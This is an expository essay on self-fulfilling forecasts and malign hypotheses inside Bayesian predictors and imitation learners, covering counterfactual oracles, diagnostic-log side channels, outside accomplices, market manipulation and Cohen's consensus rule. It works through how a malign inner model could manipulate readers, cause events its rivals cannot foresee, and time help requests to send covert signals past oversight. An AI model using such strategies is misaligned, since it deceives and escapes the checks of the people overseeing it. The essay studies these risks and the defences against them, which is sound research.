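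The loss from a small misreport grows with the square of the shift, while the gain from making the event more predictable usually grows in direct proportion to the shift. Near an accurate forecast, the gain from a small enough push towards certainty therefore normally exceeds the loss. At even odds, the gain also grows with the square of the shift, and for the response above it exceeds the loss only if the slope is greater than a half.

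The same calculation shows when M can gain weight in a mixture whose other members all report 0.5. M can move the announcement only in proportion to its weight w, so its effective slope is w times the slope of f. Some deviation gains M weight on average if and only if that product is greater than a half. When the slope of f is 0.8, M needs a weight above 0.625. So an event with a single accurate forecast can still reward a malign hypothesis, but here M needs more than twice as much weight as it does in the case of the bank with the sudden panic.

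Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem arises with every strictly proper score, not just log loss. For any such score and any accurate forecast strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response function with a slope below 1 for which some other forecast scores better. They also show that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast for a smooth response function drawn at random will almost never be accurate, except perhaps at 0 or 1. In their bank-run example, announcing about 0.97, when the true risk is 0.94, gives the lowest expected log loss, and all three accurate forecasts score worse.

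Their simulations suggest that the errors are often large. They generated 1,000 random linear response functions with five possible outcomes each and found the forecast with the best quadratic score (based on squared errors) for 948 of them. The distance between that forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. With two outcomes, even a modest influence can distort the forecast substantially. If the response function has a slope of 0.2 and the accurate forecast is 0.875, a forecaster gets the best quadratic score by announcing that the event is certain, which makes its true probability 0.9. These are toy models, and nobody knows how steeply most real events respond to forecasts.

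With two outcomes, a different score can in principle fix this. Oesterheld and colleagues construct scores that bring the best forecast as close to an accurate one as the user likes, provided the user knows a limit on the slope of the response function. But the stakes then vary exponentially, so the forecaster might gain millions for precision near two thirds and a few cents for the same precision near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper score works for every response function within such a limit. Even when such a score works, the best-scoring forecast is still near either the highest or the lowest accurate forecast, so it might well be the one that causes the bank to fail.

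Another approach is to change what the learner optimises. In 2020, Perdomo and three colleagues introduced performative prediction, a general theory of predictors that influence their own data, and distinguished two goals. A performatively optimal predictor has the lowest loss when its influence on events is taken into account. A performatively stable one has the lowest loss on the events it has brought about, with those events treated as fixed. For a single probability under a strictly proper score, the stable forecasts are exactly the accurate ones. Under suitable conditions, a learner that repeatedly adjusts its forecast to the latest results will reach one of them, and which one depends on where it starts. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer because the learner doesn't pick the outcome to improve its score.

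They prove something similar for prediction markets, where prices end up close to accurate forecasts if each trader has a small share of the money. That condition excludes M. A trader with 1 per cent of the money can hardly start a run, but one with 40 per cent can, and an ordinary mixture does not limit any hypothesis's share. Judging by the works cited in *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), research has since moved on to learners that take actions and to several predictors at once. One proposal, *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), makes predictors compete for a fixed total score.

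### Does the predictor know that it is the cause?

John_Maxwell objected that a predictor wouldn't search for self-fulfilling predictions unless someone built it to. Machine learning programs treat data about themselves like any other data. A Predict-O-Matic might model the world as containing a machine called the Predict-O-Matic without representing that machine as itself. Maxwell calls such a predictor a dualist. To account for the effect of its own announcement, it would need the content of that announcement before it had finished computing it.

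Maxwell contrasts this with a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued. Before publishing, she notices that her column would make investors sell, so the shares would no longer be overvalued. She drops the column and looks for one that will still be true after people have read it. A program that just maps data to forecasts doesn't perform this additional check, so it can make a forecast that its own publication will falsify.

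Hubinger replied that training favors simple models, and that a predictor with enough data about itself would be simpler if it used its own decision process to model itself instead of storing a separate description of that process. Maxwell doubted this because a compression program isn't unusually good at compressing its own source code. Hubinger's argument also assumes that the data contain a lot of information about the predictor, and Maxwell thought they usually wouldn't.

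Demski's reply doesn't require self-knowledge. Suppose someone regularly asks the machine what she is going to do, and often does what it predicts once she understands how. Its forecasts make her behaviour slightly more regular, it learns the new regularities, and its later forecasts make her behaviour more regular still. This process moves towards a fixed point even though neither she nor the machine is searching for one.

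Finnveden made the most useful distinction, between a predictor that learns from a fixed set of past events and one that learns from the events following its own forecasts. In the second case, training selects whatever models turn out to be right, including any that make their forecasts come true. Maxwell answered that this was closer to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn reward, and wasn't the design the objection was about. Finnveden pointed out that people might build it without noticing, thinking they were only training a forecaster. He agreed that a predictor trained on data it can't affect, and then frozen, probably wouldn't behave this way.

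The bank example falls on Finnveden's side of this distinction, because the mixture updates on banks that have read its forecasts. The update raises M's weight even though the mixture has no model of itself and never checks whether an announcement will come true. Maxwell's objection applies to a single program that forecasts without accounting for its own influence, but a mixture can contain other hypotheses that do account for it.

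In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell later described ways even a dualist could go wrong. One could arise if the predictor believes that some other machine is always right, and writes its forecast as a story, revising it until everything in it is plausible. A story in which the other machine makes a mistake looks implausible. So the predictor changes the machine's forecast in the story to match the events, then changes the events to match how people would react to the new forecast, and so on until the two agree, reaching a fixed point that nobody set out to find. Repeated use could have the same effect. If the operators keep asking the same question and the predictor keeps learning how they reacted to its last answer, it may keep changing its answer until their reaction no longer gives it a reason to.

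### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

A forecast can't start a run if no depositor reads it. Stuart Armstrong, who has long worked on how to use powerful question-answering systems safely, built a remedy on this fact. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call the design a counterfactual oracle. After the oracle has answered, a random device occasionally hides the answer from everybody. An automatic system then waits for the event, compares it with the hidden answer and assigns a score. Otherwise the oracle receives nothing and the operators shut it down before they read what it wrote. In symbols, the reward is

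R = I · S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the device hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a proper score for the answer o when the true value is F.

Because the oracle is rewarded only for hidden answers, it does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer. For the bank, that is 0.02. The operators usually publish the forecast, the depositors stay calm, and the forecast turns out to be accurate. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms this reasoning with a causal diagram. No path in the diagram leads from the real consequences of the answer back to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence those consequences.

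The answers can be quite wrong once people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If the forecast stayed hidden, each company earned a fixed amount. If investors saw it, the company earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For a company that would earn 6 if the forecast stayed hidden, the network learned to forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate.

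Sometimes the user wants this kind of error. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks hope the warnings will prove false because someone acted on them. An engineer can learn from a counterfactual oracle that a bridge will collapse if nobody hears the warning. A predictor that had to be right after publication might have to omit the danger, or predict a collapse that no repair could prevent.

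The design also requires users to specify the question well enough for an automatic system to score it. If they ask whether a treatment will work, they must test the treatment when the answer is hidden. They must not ask a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, since the first might then predict the world in which they read the second one's answer. Maxwell's follow-up suggests an easier variant: asking what would happen if everybody ignored the forecast and any similar machines. But if people never ignore them, nobody can score the answer.

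Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose an oracle that can choose only from a short list of safe answers. That could stop it from persuading people to release it, but it wouldn't save the bank, because a single "yes" when asked whether the bank will fail may be enough to start the run. They acknowledge that the worst questions for this design are those where an answer can make an unlikely event likely.

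The counterfactual oracle solves the problem for a predictor whose only goal is a high score, but M may want banks to fail. Suppose it does, its weight is 0.4, and the device hides one forecast in a hundred. M can no longer gain weight by causing a run, since the learner doesn't update on published forecasts. When the device hides a forecast of 0.99, the bank usually survives and M's weight drops below 1 per cent. Until then, M loses no weight, and on average it can bring down about 98 banks.

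Nearly all the forecasts now go unscored because their answers are hidden from the learner. M is still worse off than it was with the nuclear waste store, because it can't tell in advance which forecasts the device will hide from users. Users can reduce the damage by having the device hide more forecasts. If it hides half, M causes only one failure on average before it loses its weight, but users lose half their forecasts.

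## A predictor that also writes logs

Hiding a predictor's forecasts does little good if people read something else it writes. Engineers usually want a complicated system to keep diagnostic logs that help explain its answers. In 2020, Demski imagined a Bayesian predictor whose hypotheses can each write to such a log as well as make forecasts. A hypothesis could print a stock tip there, and somebody might act on it. The log is a side channel, a way for a hypothesis to affect the world other than through its official prediction. Demski argued that hypotheses that use the log to make the world harder to predict would eventually dominate the mixture.

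### What a surprise is worth

M gains no weight over its rivals by using the log to make the world more predictable if they predict the change equally well. Suppose every hypothesis gives even odds that a shop will be open at noon. M's message then persuades the owner to keep regular hours, which raises the chance to 0.99, and every hypothesis updates to that probability. M's expected loss falls from 0.69 nats to 0.06, but so does every rival's. M's weight relative to a rival's changes only when their forecasts differ, and here they are the same.

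Now take an event that the rivals consider very unlikely, such as a certain power station shutting down tomorrow. They give it a probability of 0.001. M writes in the log that a valve is about to fail, and an engineer who reads this may switch the station off as a precaution, which raises the true probability to 0.5. M reports 0.5. The rivals don't know about the message and still report 0.001. If the station shuts down, M's weight relative to theirs grows by a factor of 0.5/0.001, or 500. If it keeps running, the factor is 0.5/0.999, so M loses about half. M's expected gain is

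0.5 ln 500 + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.999) = 3.11 − 0.35 = 2.76 nats

This is the usual log-loss penalty for reporting 0.001 when the true probability is 0.5. The rivals incur it even though they report their best estimate, because M has made that estimate wrong.

| What M's message does | M's expected loss before | M's expected loss after | Rivals' expected loss after | M's gain on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
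| Makes the shop's hours regular, and everyone notices | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Makes a shutdown likely, and only M expects it | 0.008 | 0.69 | 3.45 | 2.76 |

M's expected loss on the power station is almost ninety times what it was before the message, but M still gains weight because its rivals do even worse.

If M starts with 5 per cent of the weight, it has 96 per cent after a shutdown and 2.6 per cent otherwise. One success makes up for about nine failures, so M would roughly break even if its messages worked only one time in ten, even though it predicted that they would work half the time. One success would also more than make up for the factor of 80 that M lost to H by deviating in the three-hypothesis example. As in the bank run, M can expect to gain on H because H's probabilities are no longer the true ones.

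M's expected gain, in nats, depends on how unlikely the rivals think the event is and how reliably M can cause it:

| Rivals' forecast | Message raises the probability to 0.5 | Message raises the probability to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 2.22 |
| 0.001 | 2.76 | 6.78 |
| 0.000001 | 6.21 | 13.62 |

### Rivals that see it coming

The strategy works only if somebody reads the log and acts on it, and the learner then sees the outcome and updates the weights. M's honest rivals must also fail to predict what M will write. If H predicts it, H reports 0.5 too. When the station shuts down, M and H then both gain a factor of 500 over the other hypotheses, but M gains nothing over H.

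It would not help H much to predict only that M will try to cause some rare event. Suppose M can choose among a thousand such events, each with an ordinary probability of 0.001, and H can't predict which one M will choose. H gives each event a probability of about 0.0015, and M still gains a factor of about 330 on the event it causes. H would do better if the learner gave every hypothesis the whole log before forecasting, because M would then need a message whose effect the other hypotheses couldn't predict.

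Once M holds nearly all the weight, the mixture makes the same forecasts as M, and M can gain little more weight. But another malign hypothesis can, in the same way, cause events that M doesn't predict. Demski therefore expected the predictor to end up dominated by hypotheses that make events as unpredictable as possible for the predictor as a whole, but still predictable by at least one hypothesis in it.

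### Genes that spread while the population shrinks

Demski compares this to natural selection, which favors genes that do better than their alternatives even if they harm the species. He imagines a gene that makes its carriers give off a toxic gas. The gas harms all the animals, but it harms carriers slightly less. Suppose it cuts the number of offspring per animal to 0.88 for carriers and 0.80 for the rest, where 1 would keep the population stable. If 1 per cent of a million animals carry the gene, then after fifty generations about 31 animals are left, and more than half of them are carriers.

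Demski took the idea from an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Read the Sequences reproduces. The essay describes a real gene on the male sex chromosome of some mice that causes all of a carrier's offspring to be male carriers. The gene spreads quickly, but if it took over a population, the population would run out of females. Demski admits that "extinction" is an exaggeration for a predictor, where nothing dies out.

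The resemblance between Bayes' rule and selection is exact in one respect. The replicator equation, a basic model of natural selection, gives a type's share of the next generation as

new share = old share × fitness of the type ÷ average fitness

This is Bayes' rule if fitness is the probability a hypothesis assigned to what happened. According to *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026), Harper and Shalizi noticed this independently in 2009. In *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009), Harper calls Bayesian inference a special case of the replicator equation, because fitness in the general equation can depend on the make-up of the population. Shalizi likewise notes in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) that in Bayesian updating, the fitness of a hypothesis doesn't depend on how common it is.

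A log can undo that simplification. Demski assumes that people pay more attention to messages from hypotheses with more weight. Suppose M's message adds half of M's weight to the probability of a shutdown. With a weight of 0.01, M raises the probability only from 0.001 to 0.006 and can expect to gain 0.006 nats. With a weight of 0.46, which M had after ten honest rounds in the three-hypothesis example, it can expect to gain 1.06 nats, about 180 times as much. M therefore has reason to forecast accurately at first and use the log later.

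Neither Shalizi's version of selection nor Demski's predictor has mutation. The predictor's set of hypotheses is large but fixed, so a manipulative hypothesis has to be in the mixture from the beginning, whereas in biology the toxic-gas gene could arise by mutation at any time.

### Why relative scoring doesn't solve it

*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes making predictors compete for a fixed total by giving each one its own score minus the average score of the others. The user asks what would happen after each possible action, then chooses one. A predictor can't gain by steering her towards an action with predictable results, because its competitors' scores would improve just as much. Rubi Hudson proves in the paper that it is then in every predictor's interest to forecast the results of the best action honestly, and that among scoring rules that treat all predictors, actions and outcomes alike,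 only zero-sum rules achieve this.

A Bayesian mixture works much like this. M's weight depends on the difference between its log loss and its rivals', so M gains nothing from predicting the shop's regular hours. But Hudson's proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. M's secret message breaks that assumption, and a zero-sum rule based on log loss would give M the same expected 2.76 nats on the power station.

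Hudson leaves differences in information for further work but reports some encouraging experiments. In a toy problem with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson got two different predictions from one neural network by randomly switching off parts of it, then scored them against each other. Training on that score removed manipulation the network had already learned, faster than training in which forecasts had no influence. But the two predictions differed only because of random noise in a shared network, so neither came from a predictor with a plan it could hide from the other.

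### Markets that pay for disasters

Anyone who can cause an event has the same incentive in a prediction market. Suppose shares that pay a dollar if the station shuts down cost a tenth of a cent. A Kelly trader who believes the probability of a shutdown is 0.5 stakes half her money. If the station shuts down, and her purchases hardly moved the price, she has about 500 times her original wealth, the same factor as M.

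Demski called this the entropy-market problem in an earlier post, *futarchy fix*. Futarchy is the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to let prediction markets make government decisions. Suppose a market puts the chance that a politician will be murdered this year at 0.001. A dollar bet on the murder pays $1,000, while a dollar bet against it pays $1.001. An assassin can therefore earn $999 per dollar bet, while a bodyguard who prevents the murder earns a tenth of a cent. Destroying something unexpectedly is also generally easier than creating it.

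In April 2026, the French weather service, Météo-France, asked police to investigate a suspected case of this kind. A temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, whose readings settled bets on the website Polymarket, had shown two sudden evening spikes. According to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, the reading rose from 16.9 to 21.9 degrees in 12 minutes during the second spike. One trader made more than $21,000 by betting that the day's high would not be 18 degrees. Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) reports that a trader who bought shortly before the second spike made 180 times the stake, which implies a market probability of a little over half a per cent. No nearby weather station recorded a similar rise. The cause was still unconfirmed when Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026) described the case in *France investigates suspected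 tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*.

If someone tampered with the sensor, they changed the recorded weather but not the actual weather. M could do the same by writing a log message that persuades an engineer to recalibrate an instrument. The learner updates on the recorded outcome, so M gains as much from a false reading as from a real event.

One defence is to ban the most dangerous bets. US law forbids prediction markets on assassination, terrorism and war, but Polymarket regularly offers such bets through its operation in Panama (Allyn, 2026, *U.S. looks into regulating prediction market sites like Kalshi and Polymarket*).

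Demski suggests changing the payoffs instead. At a price of 0.1 cents, a buyer would also have to deposit 99.8 cents, which she gets back whatever happens. She pays 99.9 cents in total and receives $1.998 if the event occurs, so she can only double her money. The deposit finances a loan to the trader on the other side, who pays 0.1 cents and receives 0.2 cents if the event doesn't occur. The assassin and the bodyguard now have the same rate of return. As Demski acknowledges, this also reduces the reward for honestly foreseeing a rare event. People can still profit from events they control.

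A learner could copy the idea by preventing any hypothesis from more than doubling its relative weight in one round. M would then gain far less from the shutdown, but an honest hypothesis would also gain far less from correctly predicting a real disaster. The learner would no longer be following Bayes' rule, which the limit on total error depends on.

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) studied forecasting schemes that give participants no reason to do anything the organiser would dislike. In their example, a company runs an internal market on whether a product will launch successfully, which gives its employees a reason to sabotage the launch. They show that avoiding such incentives may require the organiser to pay on the order of n times as much as under an ordinary scheme, where n is the number of participants.

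### Does M have to plan it?

Readers of Demski's 2020 post disagreed about how much intelligence the strategy takes. One reader thought that using logs to make the world harder to predict might be so complicated that only a deliberately deceptive hypothesis would do it. The same reader thought it might instead be simple enough that a hypothesis could start writing in the log at random and gain weight without planning to. The reader considered this second possibility a serious problem in its own right, because ruling out deception would not be enough to prevent it.

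Another reader couldn't see why a hypothesis would gain anything by writing at random, and the answer was that it can predict what it will write. If the predictor also has to forecast the contents of the log, a hypothesis that writes 20 arbitrary bits can predict all of them, while other hypotheses that give each bit even odds assign the whole string a probability of about one in a million. The hypothesis gains a factor of about a million over them without influencing anyone. This works only if the log itself is part of what the learner scores. If the text matters only through its effect on a human reader, a random message is unlikely to have effects its writer can foresee, so M presumably needs to understand the reader.

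The channel can also work without human readers. Some learners choose their own next questions, for example by looking for those on which their hypotheses disagree most. A commenter pointed out that hypotheses could then compete to steer the learner toward questions that favor them. If M correctly gives an event a probability of 0.8 and its rivals say 0.5, M gains an average of 0.19 nats on them each time the learner asks about such an event, so M has an incentive to get the learner to ask about many of them.

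The same commenter wondered whether this was a fault, because M can gain only if it knows something true that the others don't. To the commenter, it looked like a fault only if M had created the facts it knew, like someone who writes a story and then wins a trivia contest about it. This distinction seems right. An honest hypothesis that is better informed about power stations should gain weight from questions about them, whereas M's knowledge of the shutdown is useful to the user only because M caused the danger.

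### Is it just bad design?

One critic blamed the design of the predictor, which seemed to contain "players" rather than hypotheses. Logs are meant to let people understand what each hypothesis is doing, and people who understood that could probably prevent the manipulation. Demski asked whether a good design would have to do without diagnostic logs. He noted that even brains have side channels, since an EEG picks up their electrical activity from outside. He thought the useful question was what a good implementation would need.

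Removing the logs might not remove every side channel. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski mentions that models might learn to use row-hammer attacks, in which a program repeatedly accesses the same memory cells to flip bits in neighbouring ones. Kosoy uses the term "non-Cartesian daemons" for inner agents that break a system's intended rules for input and output. In the discussion, Kosoy had no satisfactory remedy for them except perhaps homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting them but might be too slow to use.

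Demski's stronger answer was that M doesn't need a separate channel. If people use the forecasts to make complicated decisions, hypotheses can compete through the consequences of those decisions. He conceded that such cases are less clear-cut than the one with the log.

Suppose a user is choosing between two suppliers. M and its rivals know equally much about the first. The second depends on a factory that M knows has an even chance of closing, while the rivals put the chance at 0.001. M expects to gain nothing on its rivals if she chooses the first supplier and 2.76 nats if she chooses the second. Without having caused the factory's problems, M can steer her towards the second supplier by understating the merits of the first. If she then rejects the first, nobody ever scores the false forecast.

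A reader of *futarchy fix* described the market version of that false forecast. A rich trader bets that a policy will end badly, the government drops the policy, and the market refunds the bet, so the trader can repeat this. One suggested remedy was to let investors back policies directly and choose each policy with a probability proportional to the money behind it. Backers of the chosen policy would lose money according to how far its results fell short of the best possible outcome. This stops traders from blocking a policy for free, but it makes investing risky even for someone who knows exactly what will happen.

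The critic who had blamed the design also asked how any fighting could occur on a training set. Demski agreed that his argument doesn't apply there if the data offer no opportunity for manipulation. The argument applies most directly to a learner that keeps updating while people use it.

### An accomplice outside

M needs neither logs nor readers if someone outside is willing to help. In a deal that Wentworth described in 2021, an outside agent produces bits that only M can predict, and M later manipulates the user in return. If the rivals give even odds on each bit, seven bits would more than make up for the factor of 80 that M lost by deviating.

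The outside agent might publish the bits on a website whose contents the predictor has to forecast. The agent has to help first, so it must simulate M well enough to tell whether M will keep its side of the bargain. It must also want something that M can later obtain by misleading the user.

The honest hypotheses must be unable to predict the string, which is probably the hardest condition to meet. The accomplice can't toss coins, because M couldn't predict those either, so it has to compute the bits. But any honest hypothesis that simulates the accomplice closely enough can predict them as well as M can. In Solomonoff induction, a program that correctly computes the whole world also computes the accomplice, so M would gain no advantage over that program. The deal looks more promising in a predictor with limited computing power, whose honest hypotheses model the world only roughly, but M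 would then have to run a simulation that takes more computing power than those hypotheses have.

Wentworth argued that a better search for accurate hypotheses wouldn't remove M in such a case, because M is the best predictor of the data. The user could exclude data that outsiders can easily choose, such as text on public websites, and score the predictor only on physical measurements. That would make the deal harder to carry out, though an accomplice with access to a sensor might still be able to choose the readings.

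## An imitator that asks for help when its models disagree

In every mixture so far, a malign hypothesis could move the forecast in proportion to its weight. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) combines hypotheses differently. Its learner imitates a person, called the demonstrator, and each hypothesis is a model of what she will do next. Under a consensus rule, the learner acts only to the extent that its leading models agree, and otherwise lets the demonstrator act. Cohen, who also doubts that simulated civilisations could control the universal prior, presented the method in February 2021 as a formal solution to the inner alignment problem.

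### Acting only where the models agree

In each round, the learner ranks its models by weight. A model belongs to the leading group if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where α is a small number chosen by the designer. For each possible action, the learner finds the lowest probability that any model in the group gives it, and takes the action with that probability:

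chance of taking action a unaided = min π(a), over the leading models π

If the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1. The remainder, θ, is the probability that the learner asks for help. When it asks, the demonstrator chooses the action and the learner updates the weights using Bayes' rule. When it acts on its own, the weights stay the same because it has learned nothing new about the demonstrator.

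Suppose the demonstrator is a pharmacist who either dispenses a prescription or holds it for checking. H is the true model of her behaviour, K is slightly inaccurate, and M contains an inner agent that has predicted her correctly until now. When a forged prescription for a dangerous drug arrives, M's prediction differs from H's.

| | Weight before | Hold | Dispense | Weight after she holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
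| H | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.626 |
| K | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.372 |
| M | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.003 |
| Ordinary mixture | | 0.79 | 0.21 | |
| Imitator acting unaided | | 0.01 | 0.01 | |

An imitator that copied the ordinary mixture would dispense the drug 21 per cent of the time. Under the consensus rule, the two minimums add up to 0.02, so the imitator asks for help with 98 per cent probability. The pharmacist will almost certainly hold the prescription, and M then loses nearly all its weight without having affected whether the drug was dispensed. If α is 0.01, M also drops out of the leading group and can no longer trigger questions.

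One time in a hundred, she dispenses the drug after all. M's weight then jumps to 95 per cent and H's falls to 2.4 per cent. In an ordinary mixture, M would now determine nearly every forecast. Here H is still in the group, so the probability that the imitator takes any given action without asking for help can't exceed the probability H gives that action.

The rule also turns disagreements into questions on which the models are scored. M could deviate without penalty on the nuclear waste store because nobody could supply the answer, but the pharmacist can always say what she would do. However, the imitator can do only what she would have done. If the government used it to choose a site for the waste, the imitator would hand the hard decisions back to officials who know no more about the next 10,000 years than before.

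### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and colleagues assume that one of the models is exactly right and has a starting weight of w. This model then has a probability of at least 1 − α/w of staying in the leading group forever. One way to prove this is with Ville's inequality. A model can leave the group only if its weight falls below α. For the true model, the reciprocal of the weight never rises on average, so the chance that it ever climbs from 1/w to 1/α is at most α/w. In the pharmacist example, w is 0.5 and α is 0.01, so H has at least a 98 per cent chance of always staying in the group.

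The learner also asks less and less often. If θₜ is the chance of asking in round t, and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

where the sum runs over all rounds. A finite sum of cubes doesn't mean a finite number of questions. If θₜ shrank as t^−0.4, for example, the imitator would never stop asking, but it would ask only about 6,600 times in the first million rounds. As long as the true model stays in the group, the imitator's own action probabilities also converge on the demonstrator's.

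For the pharmacist, the right-hand side is 120 million, which would allow a question in every round for centuries. In practice, an imitator can ask far less often than its bound allows. Cohen and colleagues simulated one that learns to recommend restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, who leave if the recommendations no longer look like the demonstrator's. It started with 531,441 models and an α of 10^−14, which puts the bound above 10^50. Over 20 runs of 32,768 rounds each, it asked about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client left.

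The bound is so loose partly because α must be smaller than w, so the bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness of their approach and suggest letting the imitator watch the demonstrator for a while before acting. That would quickly raise the true model's weight if many of its rivals made different predictions early on, but not if they differed only much later.

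While the true model is in the group, the imitator can make a bad action at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator. The imitator never takes an action unaided with a higher probability than she would, and asking her adds θ times her own probability. An action she would never take therefore remains impossible. In the pharmacist example, the chance of dispensing rises from 1 per cent to 1.98 per cent, which is almost the maximum. If θ is 1 per cent in each of 100 rounds, no sequence of events becomes more than 2.7 times as likely as if the demonstrator had been in charge.

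A guarantee for all cases is harder to obtain, because the imitator might ask unusually often in just those situations that lead to disaster. Let p be the probability that a bad event happens within t rounds if the demonstrator always acts, let s be the right-hand side of the bound on asking, and let z = t²s/27p. The probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the group is at most

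t²s / (ln z − 3 ln ln(1 + z^(1/3)))³

This bound goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. For just ten rounds with the pharmacist, it drops below 1, and so rules anything out, only when p is less than roughly 10^−1,000. The proof also assumes what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, meaning that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to whether the imitator asked for help or acted unaided.

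### The cost of keeping many models

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski raised five objections to the consensus rule, and Cohen answered them in the discussion underneath. The most practical objection is that running 100 models takes about 100 times as much computing power as running one. Demski supposed that developers would get their models by repeating the same training procedure. If it produces a safe model one time in ten, they would need around ten runs, and if one time in 10,000, around 10,000. These figures are optimistic, because at the one-in-ten rate, ten independent runs contain at least one safe model only 65 per cent of the time, and reaching 99 per cent takes 44 runs.

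Demski next objected that the runs probably wouldn't be independent either. If a training method is unsafe for some general reason, every run is likely to share the fault. In the extreme case, 100 runs are no more likely to include a safe model than a single run.

Cohen replied that the consensus rule is no slower than an ideal search for the single best model, because that search also has to examine the runners-up, which the rule keeps. He also thought any search powerful enough to find general intelligence would have to generate diverse hypotheses, so he saw no need to train one network from an enormous number of starting points.

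Demski accepted the comparison with an ideal search, but pointed out that deep learning adjusts one network step by step and never compares it with a list of alternatives. Saving earlier versions of the network wouldn't help much, because they would resemble the final one and mostly perform worse. Cohen had never claimed that adapting the rule to neural networks would be easy. He thought that a theoretical solution shows researchers where to look for a practical one, and that failing to find one in a few hours is no reason to look elsewhere.

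### Is the true model among the leaders?

The theorems assume that the learner has a model that is exactly right, and Demski doubted that any realistic learner would. Even a crude count, using 100 neurons with ten configurations each, gives 10^100 possible copies of a person's brain. Cohen answered that the assumption is realistic in theory, because an imitator can be larger than the person it imitates, but he agreed that nobody could compute every model simpler than a human brain.

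Demski illustrated the danger with Sally, a woman who has firm opinions about flowers, butter and many other small things. No model predicts all of them correctly. A benign model, Ted, happens to be right about flowers, and a malign one, Jerry, is right about butter. When butter unexpectedly becomes very important in Sally's life, Ted's wrong predictions reduce its weight so much that it drops out of the leading group. If every remaining model is malign, they can agree on a harmful action without the imitator asking for help.

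Cohen replied that such luck should affect both sides equally. If the learner considers all reasonable models, it has a benign model that accounts for butter as well as a malign one. The outcome then depends on the relative weight of the benign and malign models, as it did before butter came up. He conceded that a quicker search might find Jerry and miss his benign counterpart. Demski still worried that without an exactly right model, nothing guarantees that a fairly accurate benign one will stay among the most heavily weighted, since models that are each wrong about something can keep overtaking one another. Cohen found this worry more reasonable, but he doubted that intelligent systems would do this in practice, because they could combine two partly correct models into a better one.

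The malign models might also start with a large lead if they have shorter descriptions. Christiano's condition for confidence thresholds, that the honest hypothesis be within about 30 bits of the malign ones, indicates how large a lead the consensus rule could tolerate. Thirty bits is a factor of about a billion, and an honest model with a billionth of the weight stays in the leading group only if α is at most about 10^−9. The group could then contain up to a billion models, since at most 1/α can pass the test for membership, and any of them could interrupt the imitator. The bound on asking would also include a factor of 10^27.

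The camera program lags the simulated civilisation by 350 bits, which no usable threshold could make up for. Even a 50-bit lag would mean allowing a group of up to 10^15 models. Kosoy and Christiano disagreed about whether removing the bridge rules could bring the honest hypothesis close enough for the rule to work. Kosoy thought it could, suspecting that two physicalist agents in the same universe would come to have the same beliefs, but had no proof.

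In the discussion under *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Kosoy endorsed some version of the consensus rule, provided the prior is good enough. The rule would make the system less capable, and designers would have to decide how much capability to give up based on the other dangers they faced. Kosoy would use the resulting AI only to help design its successor, not to drive cars.

### Choosing the moment to ask

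Demski's most serious objection was that malign models still control when the imitator asks for help. For example, M could make a self-driving car hand over to a human just as the car needs to swerve. More generally, asking affects the world, so M could look for a moment when a question would set off events that end in catastrophe. The question is a side channel, like the diagnostic log. If people react to the question, the fairness assumption also fails, and the bound on bad events no longer applies.

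Cohen answered that the timing makes no difference for the car. If a human who suddenly took over would crash, accurate models predict a crash and the imitator crashes too, whether or not it asks for help. A more sensible design would imitate a driver who has had a few seconds to get ready. The system could warn people in driving simulators shortly before it might need them, and a small team could look after many cars.

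A malign model can send a secret signal only through the timing of a question. Cohen wrote that it has "one moment to err", because it has to predict the demonstrator wrongly to trigger a question, and her answer then exposes the mistake and the model loses its place. In his example, a question in round 469,712 carries about 19 bits of information. He doubted that anybody could end the world with so short a message, and thought that even a billion well-timed questions probably wouldn't be enough. Several malign models could coordinate to send a longer message, but any other model in the group could garble it by triggering questions of its own. Designers could also add noise by making the imitator ask at random once in a million rounds.

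The number of moments M has depends on α and on how badly it errs. In the pharmacist example, M left the group after one question because it assigned a probability of only 0.01 to holding the prescription. If it had assigned 0.5, the imitator would have asked about half the time, and each answer would have only halved M's weight relative to the other models. M would then have left after the fifth question. With the α of 10^−14 from the travel agency example, it could have triggered about 45 questions. A smaller α protects an honest model that starts far behind, but it also gives malign models more chances to send signals.

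M can make its influence last longer by disagreeing even less. If it moves 1 per cent of its probability away from an action that the pharmacist is certain to take, it loses only about 1 per cent of its relative weight each time the imitator asks for help. But the imitator would then ask in only one such round in a hundred, so M could no longer choose the moment with any precision.

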